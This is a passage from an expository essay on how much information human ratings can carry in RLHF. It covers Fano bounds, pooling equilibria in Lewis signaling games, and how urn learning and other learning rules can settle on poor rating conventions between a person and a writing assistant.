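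The chain can carry no more than the smaller of its two stages, and it may carry much less. Imagine that a rater's judgment has two independent parts worth one bit each: whether she wants more detail, and whether she is in a good mood. If her thumbs-up or thumbs-down depends only on her mood, each stage carries one bit, but the chain carries none about whether she wants more detail. Cao also warns against expecting the chain to reach its limit, because the best way of forming judgments may not fit the best way of expressing them.

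To get from information to errors, Cao uses Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give its standard form for M equally likely possibilities. In bits it is

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(U; Y) + 1) / log₂ M.

The inequality follows from counting the bits needed to find the true preference after the assistant has guessed. Learning whether the guess was right gives at most one bit. If it was wrong, finding the true preference takes at most log₂ M further bits. So the uncertainty left after the signal, log₂ M − I(U; Y), is at most 1 + P(error) × log₂ M, and rearranging this gives the inequality.

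Cao's lower bound adds the cost of a mistake. It uses a set of M targets, each with a matching action that loses at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. An action that fits a different target loses at least ε + Δ. If C is the average capacity of the whole chain, the average loss R satisfies

R ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. In a task where every action is simply right or wrong, ε is 0 and Δ is 1, so R is the error rate. With 1,024 possible preferences and one yes-or-no answer, the error rate is at least 1 − (1 + 1)/10 = 0.8.

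Two signals can lead to at most two correct actions, so the assistant fails in at least 1,022 of 1,024 cases, or 99.8 percent. Fano's inequality gives a weaker bound here, but it also covers noisy feedback, where the number of signals is a poor guide to how much information gets through.

Partial credit weakens the lower bound on loss. Suppose the target is a ranking of ten items and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. There are about 3.6 million rankings, and some differ in only one of the 45 pairs. With one bit of feedback, the system gets the exact ranking wrong at least 91 percent of the time, but the loss is only guaranteed to be at least about 2 percent. Finding a smaller set of rankings that differ more from one another would give a stronger bound.

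Cao also rearranges the inequality to find the capacity that a given error rate requires. An error rate of 10 percent requires at least 0.9 × log₂ M − 1 bits, which is 8 bits for 1,024 preferences and 17 for about a million. Nobody can yet apply this to real raters with confidence, and Cao lists measuring raters' capacity as a priority for future work.

### Whether more labels help

The lower bound does not depend on the number of labels, *m*. Cao concludes that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk" if the capacity and the number of possible targets stay the same. If this held for all feedback, much of the effort to collect preference data would be wasted.

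The bound holds when each label concerns a new target, as in Cao's model of a dataset. Suppose a company asks a million people one yes-or-no question each, and each person independently has one of 1,024 equally likely preferences. When the next person answers, the company has only one bit about her, and its error rate is at least 0.8. The earlier answers might help the company learn how people with each preference tend to respond, but this can't lower the bound, which already assumes the best possible decoder. In the same paper, Cao's limit on what a learner can extract from a whole dataset grows in proportion to *m*, but that information is spread over *m* different targets.

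The conclusion fails when all the labels concern one fixed preference. Scarlett and Cevher show that if the answers are independent given the preference, the total information is at most the sum of what each answer carries. So *n* yes-or-no answers can carry up to *n* bits, and for 1,024 preferences the bound becomes 1 − (*n* + 1)/10, which reaches zero at nine answers.

| Yes-or-no answers about one preference | Fano bound on error | Lowest error actually possible |
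|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.969 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A bound of zero only means that the inequality no longer rules anything out. After nine answers, the assistant still has to choose between two preferences. Ten answers are enough if the questions are well chosen, for example if the preferences are numbered in binary and each question asks about one digit. Choosing each question based on earlier answers cannot reduce this number, because every answer still adds at most one bit. Asking the same question ten times would yield one bit in total.

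Mistakes raise the number of answers needed. If the person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, each answer carries at most 0.531 bits, so conveying ten bits requires at least 19 answers.

Real RLHF can resemble either case. When raters all apply one company's guidelines, they answer varied questions about roughly the same target, so their labels together provide more information about it. When an assistant is supposed to suit each user and gets one thumbs-up or thumbs-down from each, Cao's bound applies to every user separately. The claim that more labels cannot help is therefore true of some personalization, but not of preference data in general.

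*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a sense of how much information many one-bit signals can supply together. The company's researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, rewarding it for correct answers. With about 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each, and one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training only about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training the whole model, as the researchers had expected from this count. They put the total for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, another model trained this way, at 5.3 million bits. One bit per attempt is an overestimate, since many attempts at the same problem partly repeat the same information. These rewards came from checking answers rather than asking people, but a person's thumbs-up or thumbs-down also carries at most one bit.

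Even one person's preferences can contain more than any finite set of labels reveals. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves this using lists of answer pairs in which every combination of choices is possible, so knowing someone's choices on some pairs rules out nothing about the others. The length of the longest such list is called the alignment dimension. If the lists can be arbitrarily long, no finite training sample is enough. For any sample, some list has at least four times as many pairs as the sample has labels, and the person could choose either answer in each unlabeled pair.

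Most people's tastes are more regular than that. Someone who dislikes jargon in one answer will probably dislike it in the next, and a reward model relies on such regularities to generalize. The number of labels it needs depends on how many independent distinctions remain after accounting for these regularities.

### How many comparisons an unequal pair needs

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) considers two agents that follow the same events but have different amounts of memory. The one with less memory cannot distinguish some histories that the other can. In one small simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguished 781 classes of history, and an agent with a single state distinguished 289. If all classes are equally common, the first agent must send log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 = 1.43 bits per step to make up the difference. Below this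 critical rate, the second agent confuses some histories that matter to the first, whatever protocol they use.

Counting classes can greatly overstate how many bits are required. When Nixon accounted for how often each class came up, the requirement fell to 0.29 bits per step under random behavior and 0.08 under near-optimal behavior.

Nixon then applies the theory to RLHF, with the AI as the agent with more memory and the human as the one with less. The predicted minimum number of comparisons is the memory gap in bits divided by two, plus a term for accuracy. Nixon divides by two because he estimates that each comparison conveys 1 to 2 bits. But a choice between two answers cannot carry more than 1 bit. As Nixon acknowledges in a footnote, the higher figure requires graded answers, such as a five-point scale, and is a modeling assumption. For plain comparisons the divisor should be one,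 so a gap of 10 bits would take at least 10 comparisons instead of 5. Predictable choices would raise that number further, because a choice carries at most 0.469 bits when the system already assigns 90 percent probability to one answer.

A more basic difficulty is that Nixon's theorem concerns messages from the agent with more memory to the agent with less, which here means from the AI to the human, while preference comparisons go from the human to the AI. A person can only pass on distinctions she makes, and in this model the AI can already represent all of them, so the memory gap sets no minimum for her feedback. The theorem better fits an AI that has to explain its plans to a human overseer. Nixon presents the implications for RLHF as qualitative, partly because nobody knows how many classes real people and language models distinguish.

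### Repetition removes noise but not merging

Labels provide cumulative information when they answer different questions about one preference. Developers also collect several labels for the same question, and what they gain depends on whether the code is noisy or gives different preferences the same label.

The table compares two versions of the writing assistant example. In the first, the pair uses the signaling system, but the person slips in one press out of ten, hitting each wrong button equally often. In the second, the pair uses the partial pooling code and she never slips. In both, she presses repeatedly for the same preference and the assistant makes the best use of her presses.

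| Presses | Signaling system with slips: bits | Success | Partial pooling without slips: bits | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.016 | 90% | 0.918 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.476 | 98% | 0.918 | 67% |
| Ever more | approaches 1.585 | approaches 100% | 0.918 | 67% |

After one press, the codes differ by only about a tenth of a bit, which could lead a designer to underestimate how much they differ after more presses. Under the noisy signaling system, a 2 is 18 times as likely from someone who wants B as from someone who wants C (0.9 against 0.05), so two such presses multiply the odds of B over C by 18 × 18 = 324. Under the pooling code, the odds between B and C stay even.

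When raters compare two answers and disagree only because of noise, enough labels let a majority vote or a fitted model approximate the probability that people prefer an answer, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains. But if people who want B and people who want C would choose the first answer equally often, we cannot tell the two groups apart even with a perfect estimate of that probability. Repetition can also fail to remove noise if the errors are correlated, for instance because a rater is tired for a whole session.

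Two preferences can also produce almost the same answers. If people with one preference choose the first answer 50 percent of the time and people with another choose it 51 percent of the time, about 27,000 independent answers would in principle separate them with 95 percent reliability. A better question can require far fewer answers. In the pooling example, the assistant could respond to a 2 by asking whether the person wants sources, and her answer would supply the missing 0.667 bits.

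## Pooling equilibria, where one signal covers several preferences

The person and the writing assistant can get stuck with the partial pooling code even though they have enough ratings to avoid it, because switching to a better code requires both to change at once.

### Why neither side can improve the code alone

A rule for signaling and a rule for acting are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own rule. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes full from partial pooling in games where both players always earn the same payoff. In full pooling, the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, so no information gets through. In partial pooling, only some of the information gets through. This takes at least three states, because merging the only two states would leave nothing to convey.

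In the example, let *x* be the probability that a person who wants A presses 1 rather than 3. As before, *q* is the probability that the assistant responds to a 2 with B rather than C. Pressing 1 or 3 always gets the person A, while pressing 2 gets her B with probability *q* and C with probability 1 − *q*. So she can't do better than to press 1 or 3 if she wants A, and 2 if she wants B or C.

The assistant has no better option either. Everyone who presses 1 or 3 wants A, so any other response to those ratings fails. After a 2, B and C are equally good choices, and A always fails.

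Now suppose *x* and *q* are both one half, and one or both sides switch to the signaling system in which 1, 2 and 3 stand for A, B and C. The table gives the success rates.

| | Assistant keeps its rule | Assistant switches |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps her rule | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Person switches | 1/2 | 1 |

If only the person switches, she presses 3 when she wants C but still gets A. If only the assistant switches, people who press 3 because they want A get C. A company could make both changes on the same day by updating its software and telling its users, but two players who learn only from their own successes can't coordinate the switch this way.

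### Strict, evolutionary and neutral stability

An equilibrium is strict if a player who changes alone always does worse. Signaling systems are strict, because each rating has its own preference and any other press or response leads to a failure. The partial pooling code is not, since the person can shift presses between 1 and 3 at no cost and the assistant can change *q* at no cost. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, shows that signaling systems are the only strict equilibria when there are equally many states, signals and acts. (If the players' interests conflict, partial pooling can be strict too.)

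Strictness concerns two players, whereas evolutionary stability concerns a population in which nearly everyone uses a strategy *s* and a few newcomers use another strategy *t*. Each strategy says both how to signal and how to respond. If *u*(*s*, *t*) is the average payoff of *s* against *t*, then *s* is evolutionarily stable when, for every other *t*,

*u*(*s*, *s*) > *u*(*t*, *s*), or *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*t*, *s*) and *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*t*, *t*).

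A code is evolutionarily stable if newcomers do worse against the majority, or if they tie against the majority and do worse among themselves than the majority does against them. Neutral stability also allows a tie in the second comparison, so newcomers can't gain an advantage, but selection may not drive them out. In Lewis's game, the evolutionarily stable codes are exactly the strict equilibria, so partial pooling can be neutrally stable at best.

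Wärneryd (1993) showed that signaling systems are the only neutrally stable codes if everyone follows the same fixed rule, and he expected trial and error to produce them. But in a simulation by Nowak and Krakauer (1999), two events ended up sharing one signal while another signal went unused. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006) accounts for such results by extending the analysis to mixed populations, in which some people might press 1 to signal A and others might press 3.

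Her test uses two tables of probabilities. The tables for the pooling code are below, with the person's rule on the left and the assistant's on the right.

| Preference | Presses 1 | Presses 2 | Presses 3 | Rating | Does A | Does B | Does C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | *q* | 1 − *q* |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An equilibrium is neutrally stable if and only if it meets two conditions. First, at least one side's table has no column of zeros, so there can't be both an unused rating and a behavior that the assistant never produces. Second, no column in either table has its largest entry more than once, unless that entry is 0 or 1. Preferences that share one signal therefore can't share a second. The pooling code meets both conditions whenever *x* and *q* are strictly between 0 and 1.

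Another code with the same success rate fails the test. Suppose people press 1 for A but choose between 2 and 3 at random, with equal probability, whether they want B or C, and the assistant responds to either rating with B or C at random. This code also succeeds two thirds of the time. But newcomers who use 2 for B and 3 for C do just as well with everyone else and always succeed with one another, so they spread. We therefore can't predict from the success rate alone whether a bad code will last.

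### How a population gets trapped

Here the replicator dynamics describe a population of people and a population of assistants that meet at random. Each combination of *x* and *q* is a different pooling code, so the codes form a square with *x* along one side and *q* along the other. All these codes succeed two thirds of the time, so selection does not move a population from one to another.

To see whether selection can move it off the square, add a few newcomers who use 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C. While they are rare, they mostly meet the old population:

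newcomer people succeed (1 + *q*)/3 of the time

newcomer assistants succeed (1 + *x*)/3 of the time

The old population succeeds 2/3 of the time, which is more than either unless *q* or *x* equals 1. At the center of the square, where *q* and *x* are both one half, the newcomers succeed only half the time, so their share shrinks at a rate of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Huttegger and colleagues also calculate that small departures from the center die out at this rate.

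At the corner where *x* and *q* both equal 1, nobody presses 3 and the assistants never produce C. Newcomers can therefore use 3 to mean C without confusing anyone. They tie with the old population at 2/3 and always succeed with one another, so both kinds of newcomer spread. Each of the other corners also has an unused rating and a preference the assistants never satisfy, and newcomers who use that rating to signal that preference can take over.

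An unused rating is not enough by itself. If *x* is 1 but *q* is one half, nobody presses 3, and a newcomer who presses it because she wants C gets A from the old assistants. If she had pressed 2 like everyone else, she would have got C half the time.

Inside the square, newcomers can succeed only with a head start. Newcomer people do better than the old ones once the share of assistants that have switched exceeds

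(1 − *q*)/(3 − *x* − *q*).

This is one quarter at the center and about 1 percent when *x* and *q* are both 0.99. Synonyms that people use regularly are therefore hard to repurpose, while a rating that people have almost stopped using is easy to repurpose.

When Huttegger and colleagues simulated the three-state game from random starting points, about 4.7 percent of the populations ended in partial pooling. They checked that these populations were settling there and not just moving very slowly. Barrett's simulated pairs of individual learners also got stuck in partial pooling.

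With two equally likely states, almost every population reaches a signaling system. In a fully pooling population, everyone succeeds half the time. Newcomers who use a signaling system also succeed half the time with the others, whatever mix of pooling strategies the others use, and always succeed with one another. They lose nothing at first because nobody else uses the signals to convey anything. In the three-state trap, the old code already works for people who want A, so newcomers who give one of its signals a new meaning lose some of that success.

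### What the proofs assume

Pawlowitsch assumes that all states are equally likely, that signals are free and that exactly one act fits each state. With *n* states and *n* signals, she shows that every population eventually converges, and that exactly *n*! codes, the signaling systems, attract every population that starts close enough. Neutrally stable pooling codes are less strongly stable but still trap populations, because a population that starts nearby stays nearby, though it need not return to exactly the same mixture.

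Huttegger proves that, whatever the frequencies of the states, a randomly chosen starting point has a positive probability of leading to a pooling code when there are three or more states and as many signals and acts as states. With two states, this happens only if one state is more common than the other, and some populations then end up in full pooling. His proofs don't show how many populations end up pooling.

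*Robustness in Signaling Games* (Huttegger, 2007) covers a wider class of processes in which better strategies grow faster, though not necessarily in proportion to their advantage. Average success still never falls, and signaling systems still attract nearby populations. The traps are less certain, because under some of these processes a population approaching the pooling square might curve away toward a corner and escape.

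The synonyms in the example also depend on the two buttons taking exactly the same effort to press. If pressing 3 took slightly more effort than pressing 1, people who want A would gradually stop pressing it. In *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, Jäger (2008) studies games in which no two signals have the same cost and no two states are equally frequent. He finds that some populations still get trapped, but in codes other than the one in the example.

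In one of his examples, one state occurs 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. One signal is free, and the other costs a tenth of the payoff for a success. Everyone sends the free signal, and the receivers respond with the act for the common state. They would respond to the costly signal with the act for the rare state less than 10 percent of the time, so a sender in the rare state expects to lose more from sending it than she would gain. The receivers have no reason to change this response because nobody sends the costly signal. The population earns an average of 0.75, although a signaling system would earn 0.975.

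### Chance, mutation and small populations

Selection does not keep a population at any particular point of the pooling square, so random changes can move it around the square. If this neutral drift brings it to a corner, a signaling system can take over. Similarly, Jäger proves that in his games, some sequence of steps by selection or drift leads from any starting point to a code that drift cannot undo. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes, and in a large population with little mutation it may take arbitrarily long.

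He suggests a possible case from the history of German. In Proto-Germanic, a long *a* merged into a long *o*, leaving the language without a long *a*. Old High German regained one only centuries later, through an apparently unrelated sound change.

Mutation, in which players adopt random strategies at a small rate, has a more systematic effect. Huttegger and colleagues find that a mutation rate of 1 percent replaces the whole square with a single resting point near its center, where each of the four pooling strategies has a share of about 0.487 in its population. The point is unstable, but some small departures from it grow at a rate of only about 0.003, so a population may stay near it for a long time. In their simulations with mutation rates of 1 and 0.1 percent, every population eventually came close to a signaling system.

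Their calculation includes only 6 of the 27 strategies on each side. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) extends the analysis to the full three-state game. It lists every equilibrium and finds only four possible success rates: 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. When mutation rates are small, all the resting points it finds near these equilibria are unstable except those near signaling systems. The evidence for some pooling codes is numerical. The paper's summary covers cases where neither side's mutation rate is more than twice the other's.

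These models assume populations so large that chance averages out. Huttegger and colleagues also simulated finite populations. At each step, one strategy on each side is copied, with a probability that depends on how common and how successful it is, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen member. The table shows how many runs of the three-state game ended at or near a signaling system.

| Members on each side | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
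|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

With 100 members spread over 27 strategies, each strategy starts with about four members, so a useful one can easily die out by chance. Without mutation, it never comes back. A finite population also gets stuck in a different way, because all its members eventually follow the same rule. If every sender presses 2 for both B and C, no change among the assistants can help them tell B from C.

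The drawback of mutation is that players who pick a strategy at random often fail. At a mutation rate of 5 percent, even the populations near a signaling system succeeded only about 90 percent of the time. If we count each failed run as a success rate of two thirds, populations of 10,000 averaged about 98 percent without mutation and 90 percent with it. More populations found a good code with mutation, but the constant experimenting lowered the average by more than this raised it. It would make sense to experiment early and then stop, but the simulations did not test this.

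### When merging does no harm

Lewis's game assumes that every state needs a different act, but different preferences often call for the same behavior. Suppose that preference A in the example covers people who want short answers because they read on a phone and people who want them because they are in a hurry. Counting these as two preferences gives four with B and C, and we assume all four are equally likely. A code that assigns rating 1 to both groups carries only 1.5 of the 2 bits, yet the assistant always succeeds because the same behavior suits both.

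Using one signal for several preferences does no harm when the same act is best for all of them. Whether such an act exists depends on what the assistant can do. For example, a person in a hurry and a person reading on a phone may share a signal because the same response is best for both. If a new version of the assistant can put a one-line summary at the top, the person in a hurry may want it while the phone reader does not. The signal then no longer tells the assistant which response is best for each person, although neither the people nor the ratings have changed.

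### When merging is the best available

Merging can also be unavoidable. With only two ratings for A, B and C, a success rate of two thirds is the best possible, but with three ratings the same rate means one is wasted. Whether a pooling code is bad therefore depends on how it compares with the best code the available signals allow.

When there are fewer signals than preferences, even a strict equilibrium can pool preferences in a way that lowers the average payoff. Jäger gives an example with three preferences, whose frequencies are 50, 30 and 20 percent, and two signals, one free and one that costs 0.1. In one evolutionarily stable code, senders use the costly signal only for the rarest preference, and the average payoff is 0.68. Using it only for the 30 percent preference instead would raise the average to 0.77.

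When preferences vary continuously, no finite set of ratings can separate them all. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, study this case with infinitely many states, finitely many signals and no conflict of interest. In equilibrium, the signals divide the states into convex categories, so if two states belong to a category, everything between them does too. The strict equilibria are Voronoi languages. In these, the receiver responds to each signal with an act that is the best estimate of the state given that signal, and each category contains the states that lie closer to its act than to any other.

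Suppose people want answers of anywhere from 0 to 1,000 words, with every length equally likely, and a miss is worse the further off it is. In the best code with two buttons, people who want fewer than 500 words press one button and get 250 words, and everyone else presses the other and gets 750. The average miss is 125 words, compared with 250 if the assistant always wrote 500. With five buttons, it falls to 50. Each button still covers infinitely many preferences, but they are similar enough that one length comes close to satisfying all of them.

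Jäger and colleagues show that stable codes of this kind can still be worse than the best available code. Suppose preferences are spread evenly over length, from 0 to 10, and formality, from 0 to 9, and the loss is the squared distance between what the person wants and what she gets. Two buttons that separate short from long answers leave an average loss of 8.8, while two that separate casual from formal answers leave a loss of 10.0, but the second code is stable too. If the person starts to take length into account a little, the boundary between the buttons tilts slightly. As the two sides then take turns adjusting to each other, each round removes about 18 percent of the tilt, and the code goes back to ignoring length.

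## How learning settles on a poor convention

The populations in the last section selected among existing rules, but a person and her assistant have to build a code from nothing. If they use urn learning, a few lucky rounds can push them toward partial pooling. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still describes urn learning as a common choice.

### Four lucky rounds

In urn learning, the two sides always add matching balls. If the person adds a ball marked 2 to her B urn, the assistant adds a ball marked B to its urn for rating 2. One table of counts therefore describes both sides. The person uses the row for her preference, and the assistant uses the column for the rating it sees. At the start, every count is 1, and an attempt succeeds a third of the time.

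The success in the earlier example, when the person wanted B, pressed 2 and got B, raises the count for B and 2 to 2. The next time she wants B, her chance of success is 42 percent instead of 33. Her chance when she wants A or C falls to 31 percent, because the assistant is now less likely to respond to a 2 with either.

Suppose the next three successes are A with rating 1, A with rating 3, and C with rating 2. The counts are then as follows.

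| Preference | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When a person wants C, the probability that she presses 2 and gets C is 2/4 × 2/5 = 0.2. The probability that she presses 3 and gets C is 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625. The pair is therefore about three times as likely to reinforce rating 2 for C as rating 3, even though rating 2 is already used for B. The overall success rate has risen from 33 to 36 percent, so neither side has any sign that something is going wrong.

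After four rounds the outcome is still open, since C might well succeed with rating 3 next. But each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. In Barrett's pooling run, described earlier, the sender's urn for state C ended with 126,805 balls for the bottleneck signal and three in total for the other two signals. The receiver almost never responded to those two signals with C. At these counts, C would succeed through one of them in about one of every 4.5 billion rounds in which C came up, and that success would add a single ball.

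### Why two preferences are safe and three are not

With two equally likely preferences and two ratings, early luck does not prevent learning from reaching a signaling system. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved this in *Learning to signal* (2009), and Skyrms reports the proof. If the urns start equal, each of the two signaling systems has a probability of one half.

Their argument follows a single quantity. Let *a*₁ be the share of all balls that link preference A to rating 1, and define *a*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ in the same way. The quantity is

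Q = *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁.

When Q is zero, the ratings carry no information, but random draws keep moving Q away from zero. If Q is positive, the code "1 for A, 2 for B" is ahead and Q tends to grow, while if Q is negative, the opposite code is ahead and Q tends to fall further. Both codes are perfect, so it doesn't matter which one the pair settles on.

With three preferences, a poor code can also extend its lead. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, study any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They define the efficiency of a pairing, such as C with rating 2, as

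efficiency = (its count × total count) / (row total × column total).

A pairing's share of the balls is expected to grow if its efficiency is above the average for all balls, and to shrink if it is below. This is the replicator dynamics again, with pairings in place of strategies. In the table above, the average efficiency is 1.09. The four pairings that make up the pooling code each have an efficiency of 1.3, and the other five are all below 0.82. So after four successes, the shares are already expected to move toward partial pooling.

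Hu and colleagues prove that the chance of success never falls on average from one round to the next, and that it converges. To describe the codes that learning can end in, they link a preference to a rating if the two players keep reinforcing that combination forever. These links divide the preferences and ratings into connected groups. A code has a positive probability of being the final one if every preference and rating has at least one link and each group contains exactly one preference or exactly one rating.

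The partial pooling code qualifies. One part contains preference A and ratings 1 and 3, and the other contains preferences B and C and rating 2. With three preferences and three ratings, exactly 15 patterns qualify, of which six are signaling systems and nine are partial pooling codes. A pattern's success rate is its number of parts divided by the number of preferences, because a part with *k* preferences and one rating succeeds 1/*k* of the time for each of those preferences.

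Much worse codes are possible when there are more preferences. With eight preferences and eight ratings, one preference could use seven ratings while the other seven preferences share the remaining rating. This code has two parts and succeeds a quarter of the time. Barrett had conjectured that urn learning never ends below one half when there are at least as many signals as states, but the theorem shows that it can. We need simulations to find out how often this happens.

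### How often simulated pairs get stuck

Barrett ran each game a thousand times, with a million rounds per run. When all states were equally likely, 9.6 percent of the runs with three states failed to approach a signaling system, compared with 21.9 percent of those with four states and 59.4 percent of those with eight. He found more failures when some states were rarer than others.

As the number of states grows, failures become more common but milder. A failed run with three states still succeeds two-thirds of the time, and one with four states usually succeeds three-quarters of the time. With eight states, most failed runs succeeded between 75 and 87.5 percent of the time, and none of the thousand runs ended below 50 percent. The very bad codes that Hu and colleagues allow must therefore be rare.

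More practice helps at first and then stops helping. In the four-state game, every run had a success rate below 80 percent after 100 rounds, and 95 percent of runs still did after 1,000. That share fell to 32 percent after 10,000 rounds and 22 percent after a million. It was 19 percent after a hundred million rounds, but Barrett made only 100 runs of that length, so the difference from 22 percent could easily be due to chance.

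For a real person, the start of that record may matter more than the end. Someone who rates ten answers a day needs over three months to reach 1,000 ratings, and by then urn learners have barely begun to communicate. Urn learning is therefore a poor model of anything that has to work within months, whether or not it gets stuck later.

The task is partly responsible, because the pooling code is an equilibrium for any two players who change their rules one at a time. But equilibrium alone doesn't explain why a pair stays there. Urn learners stay because a success permanently reinforces the choice that led to it, while a failure does nothing to weaken that choice. Other learning rules for the same game give very different results.

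### Punishing failure

Barrett's simplest change was to remove balls after a failure, while always keeping at least one of each kind. The table shows how this affected a thousand runs of a million rounds each.

| Balls added after a success / removed after a failure | Four states: runs above 80% success | Eight states: runs above 87.5% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 / 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
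| 2 / 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 / 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |
| 1 / 2 | 76.0% | – |

The improvement depends on how many balls the bottleneck signal gains on average. When two preferences share a rating, pressing it succeeds half the time. If a success adds three balls and a failure removes one, each press adds one ball on average, so the habit grows. If a success adds one and a failure removes one, the gains and losses cancel on average, while choices that always succeed keep gaining balls.

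Too much punishment can keep the pair from learning. With eight states, a first guess is wrong seven times out of eight, so punishments as large as the rewards cancel the effect of most successes before the pair can repeat them. Nearly a fifth of those runs ended below 50 percent success. Equal rewards and punishments are the best setting for four states but one of the worst for eight, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know how many preferences people have.

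A rule that psychologists fitted to human learning partly solves this problem. In the adjustable reference point model, the reward is the payoff minus a reference point, which drifts toward recent payoffs. The reference point starts at zero, so early failures carry no penalty. As the players succeed more often, it rises and failures start to count as losses. At the settings Barrett used, a pair that succeeds two thirds of the time would have a reference point of about one half. A success is then worth +0.5 and a failure −0.5, and at those values the bottleneck signal stops gaining weight. The model also lets old rewards fade slowly, which is enough to make that signal lose weight. All 617 of Barrett's three-state runs with these settings passed 99 percent success, although 5 percent of runs failed when he gave the players much smaller starting weights.

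### Forgetting

Fading memory can free a pair from a poor convention even without punishment. In one version, Barrett multiplied every count in every urn by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after each round. All 100 runs with three, four and eight states then approached perfect success. Adding noise to the sender's signals did not help. The disturbance has to grow with the number of balls in the urns, because a few stray signals make no difference to an urn with a hundred thousand balls.

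Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, measured how the rate of forgetting affects success. They used the reference point model with three states, one of which came up 80 percent of the time. When the players forgot 0.1 percent of their accumulated rewards per round, 36 percent of runs ended below 93 percent success, but the best run reached 99.7 percent. At 1 percent forgetting, no run ended below 93 percent, and the average was 98.6 percent. At 30 percent forgetting, there were still no runs below 93 percent, but the average was down to 93.7 percent because the players also forgot what worked.

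Players can forget a lot and still signal accurately if they favor higher-weighted choices strongly enough. In another model, the weight of a choice is an average of past payoffs that favors recent ones, and the probability of the choice is proportional to *e* raised to λ times its weight. With λ at 20 or 25 and the latest payoff making up 99 percent of the average, all 1,000 runs came close to a signaling system within 10,000 rounds. With λ at 5, none did at any rate of forgetting, because the players kept choosing too randomly.

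### Changing course after a failure

Win-stay/lose-randomize is the limiting case of forgetting. Each preference has one current rating, and each rating has one current behavior. After a success, the person and the assistant change nothing. After a failure, the person picks a rating at random for the preference she just had, and the assistant picks a behavior at random for the rating it just saw.

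Suppose the person presses 1 when she wants A and 2 when she wants B or C, and the assistant responds to 1, 2 and 3 with A, B and A. When she wants C, she presses 2 and gets B. She then switches to 3 for C with probability 1/3, and the assistant keeps B for 2 with probability 1/3. If she wants C again, she presses 3 and gets A. She then keeps 3 for C, and the assistant switches to C for 3, each with probability 1/3. So whenever she wants C twice in a row, the pair has a 1/81 chance of repairing the code this way, while urn learners stuck with the same code have almost no chance.

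Barrett and Zollman prove this for any number of states, provided there are equally many signals and acts and every state sometimes occurs. If two preferences share a rating, at least one of them must be failing, and some other rating must be free. There is always a chance that the person switches the failing preference to the free rating while the assistant keeps its responses the same. Once every preference has its own rating, the assistant can correct its responses one at a time. Because the number of possible codes is finite and the pair keeps getting such chances, the two will, with probability one, eventually reach a code that never fails, after which neither changes.

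This result does not hold under win-stay/lose-shift, a small variation in which a player who fails must choose something different. In a game with two states, both players may then switch at the same time, fail again, switch back, and repeat this cycle forever. Of the 16 combinations of rules they could start with, only the two signaling systems lead to perfect success.

Players can avoid getting stuck in a poor convention by being slow to abandon a choice. In win-stay/lose-shift with inertia, a player changes a choice only after it has failed *i* times in a row. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) proves that such players reach a signaling system with probability one for any levels of inertia, except in the two-state game when both players have an inertia of 1.

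Patience can also make learning faster. In the code above, B and C share rating 2, and the assistant responds to it with B. Suppose both sides have an inertia of 2, and the person wants C, then B, then C. The success with B resets the assistant's count of failures for rating 2 but not the person's count for C, which reaches two. She therefore looks for another rating for C, while the assistant keeps the response that works for B. With an inertia of 1, both would have changed after the first failure, and B would have lost its working code.

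In simulations of 100,000 pairs, players learned fastest with an inertia of about 3 in games with two states, 6 with five and 8 with ten. Pairs often did better when the two players had different inertia levels. They took about 90 rounds to become nearly perfect in two-state games. In ten-state games they took about 6,000 rounds to pass 90 percent success, whereas urn learners nearly always get stuck in a game of that size.

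### Checking one rating at a time

Ordinary urn learners pool partly because each urn contains no record of the others. For example, the person's urn for C doesn't record that she already uses rating 2 for B. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer (2025) fixes this by giving the person one urn for each rating, filled with balls for the preferences.

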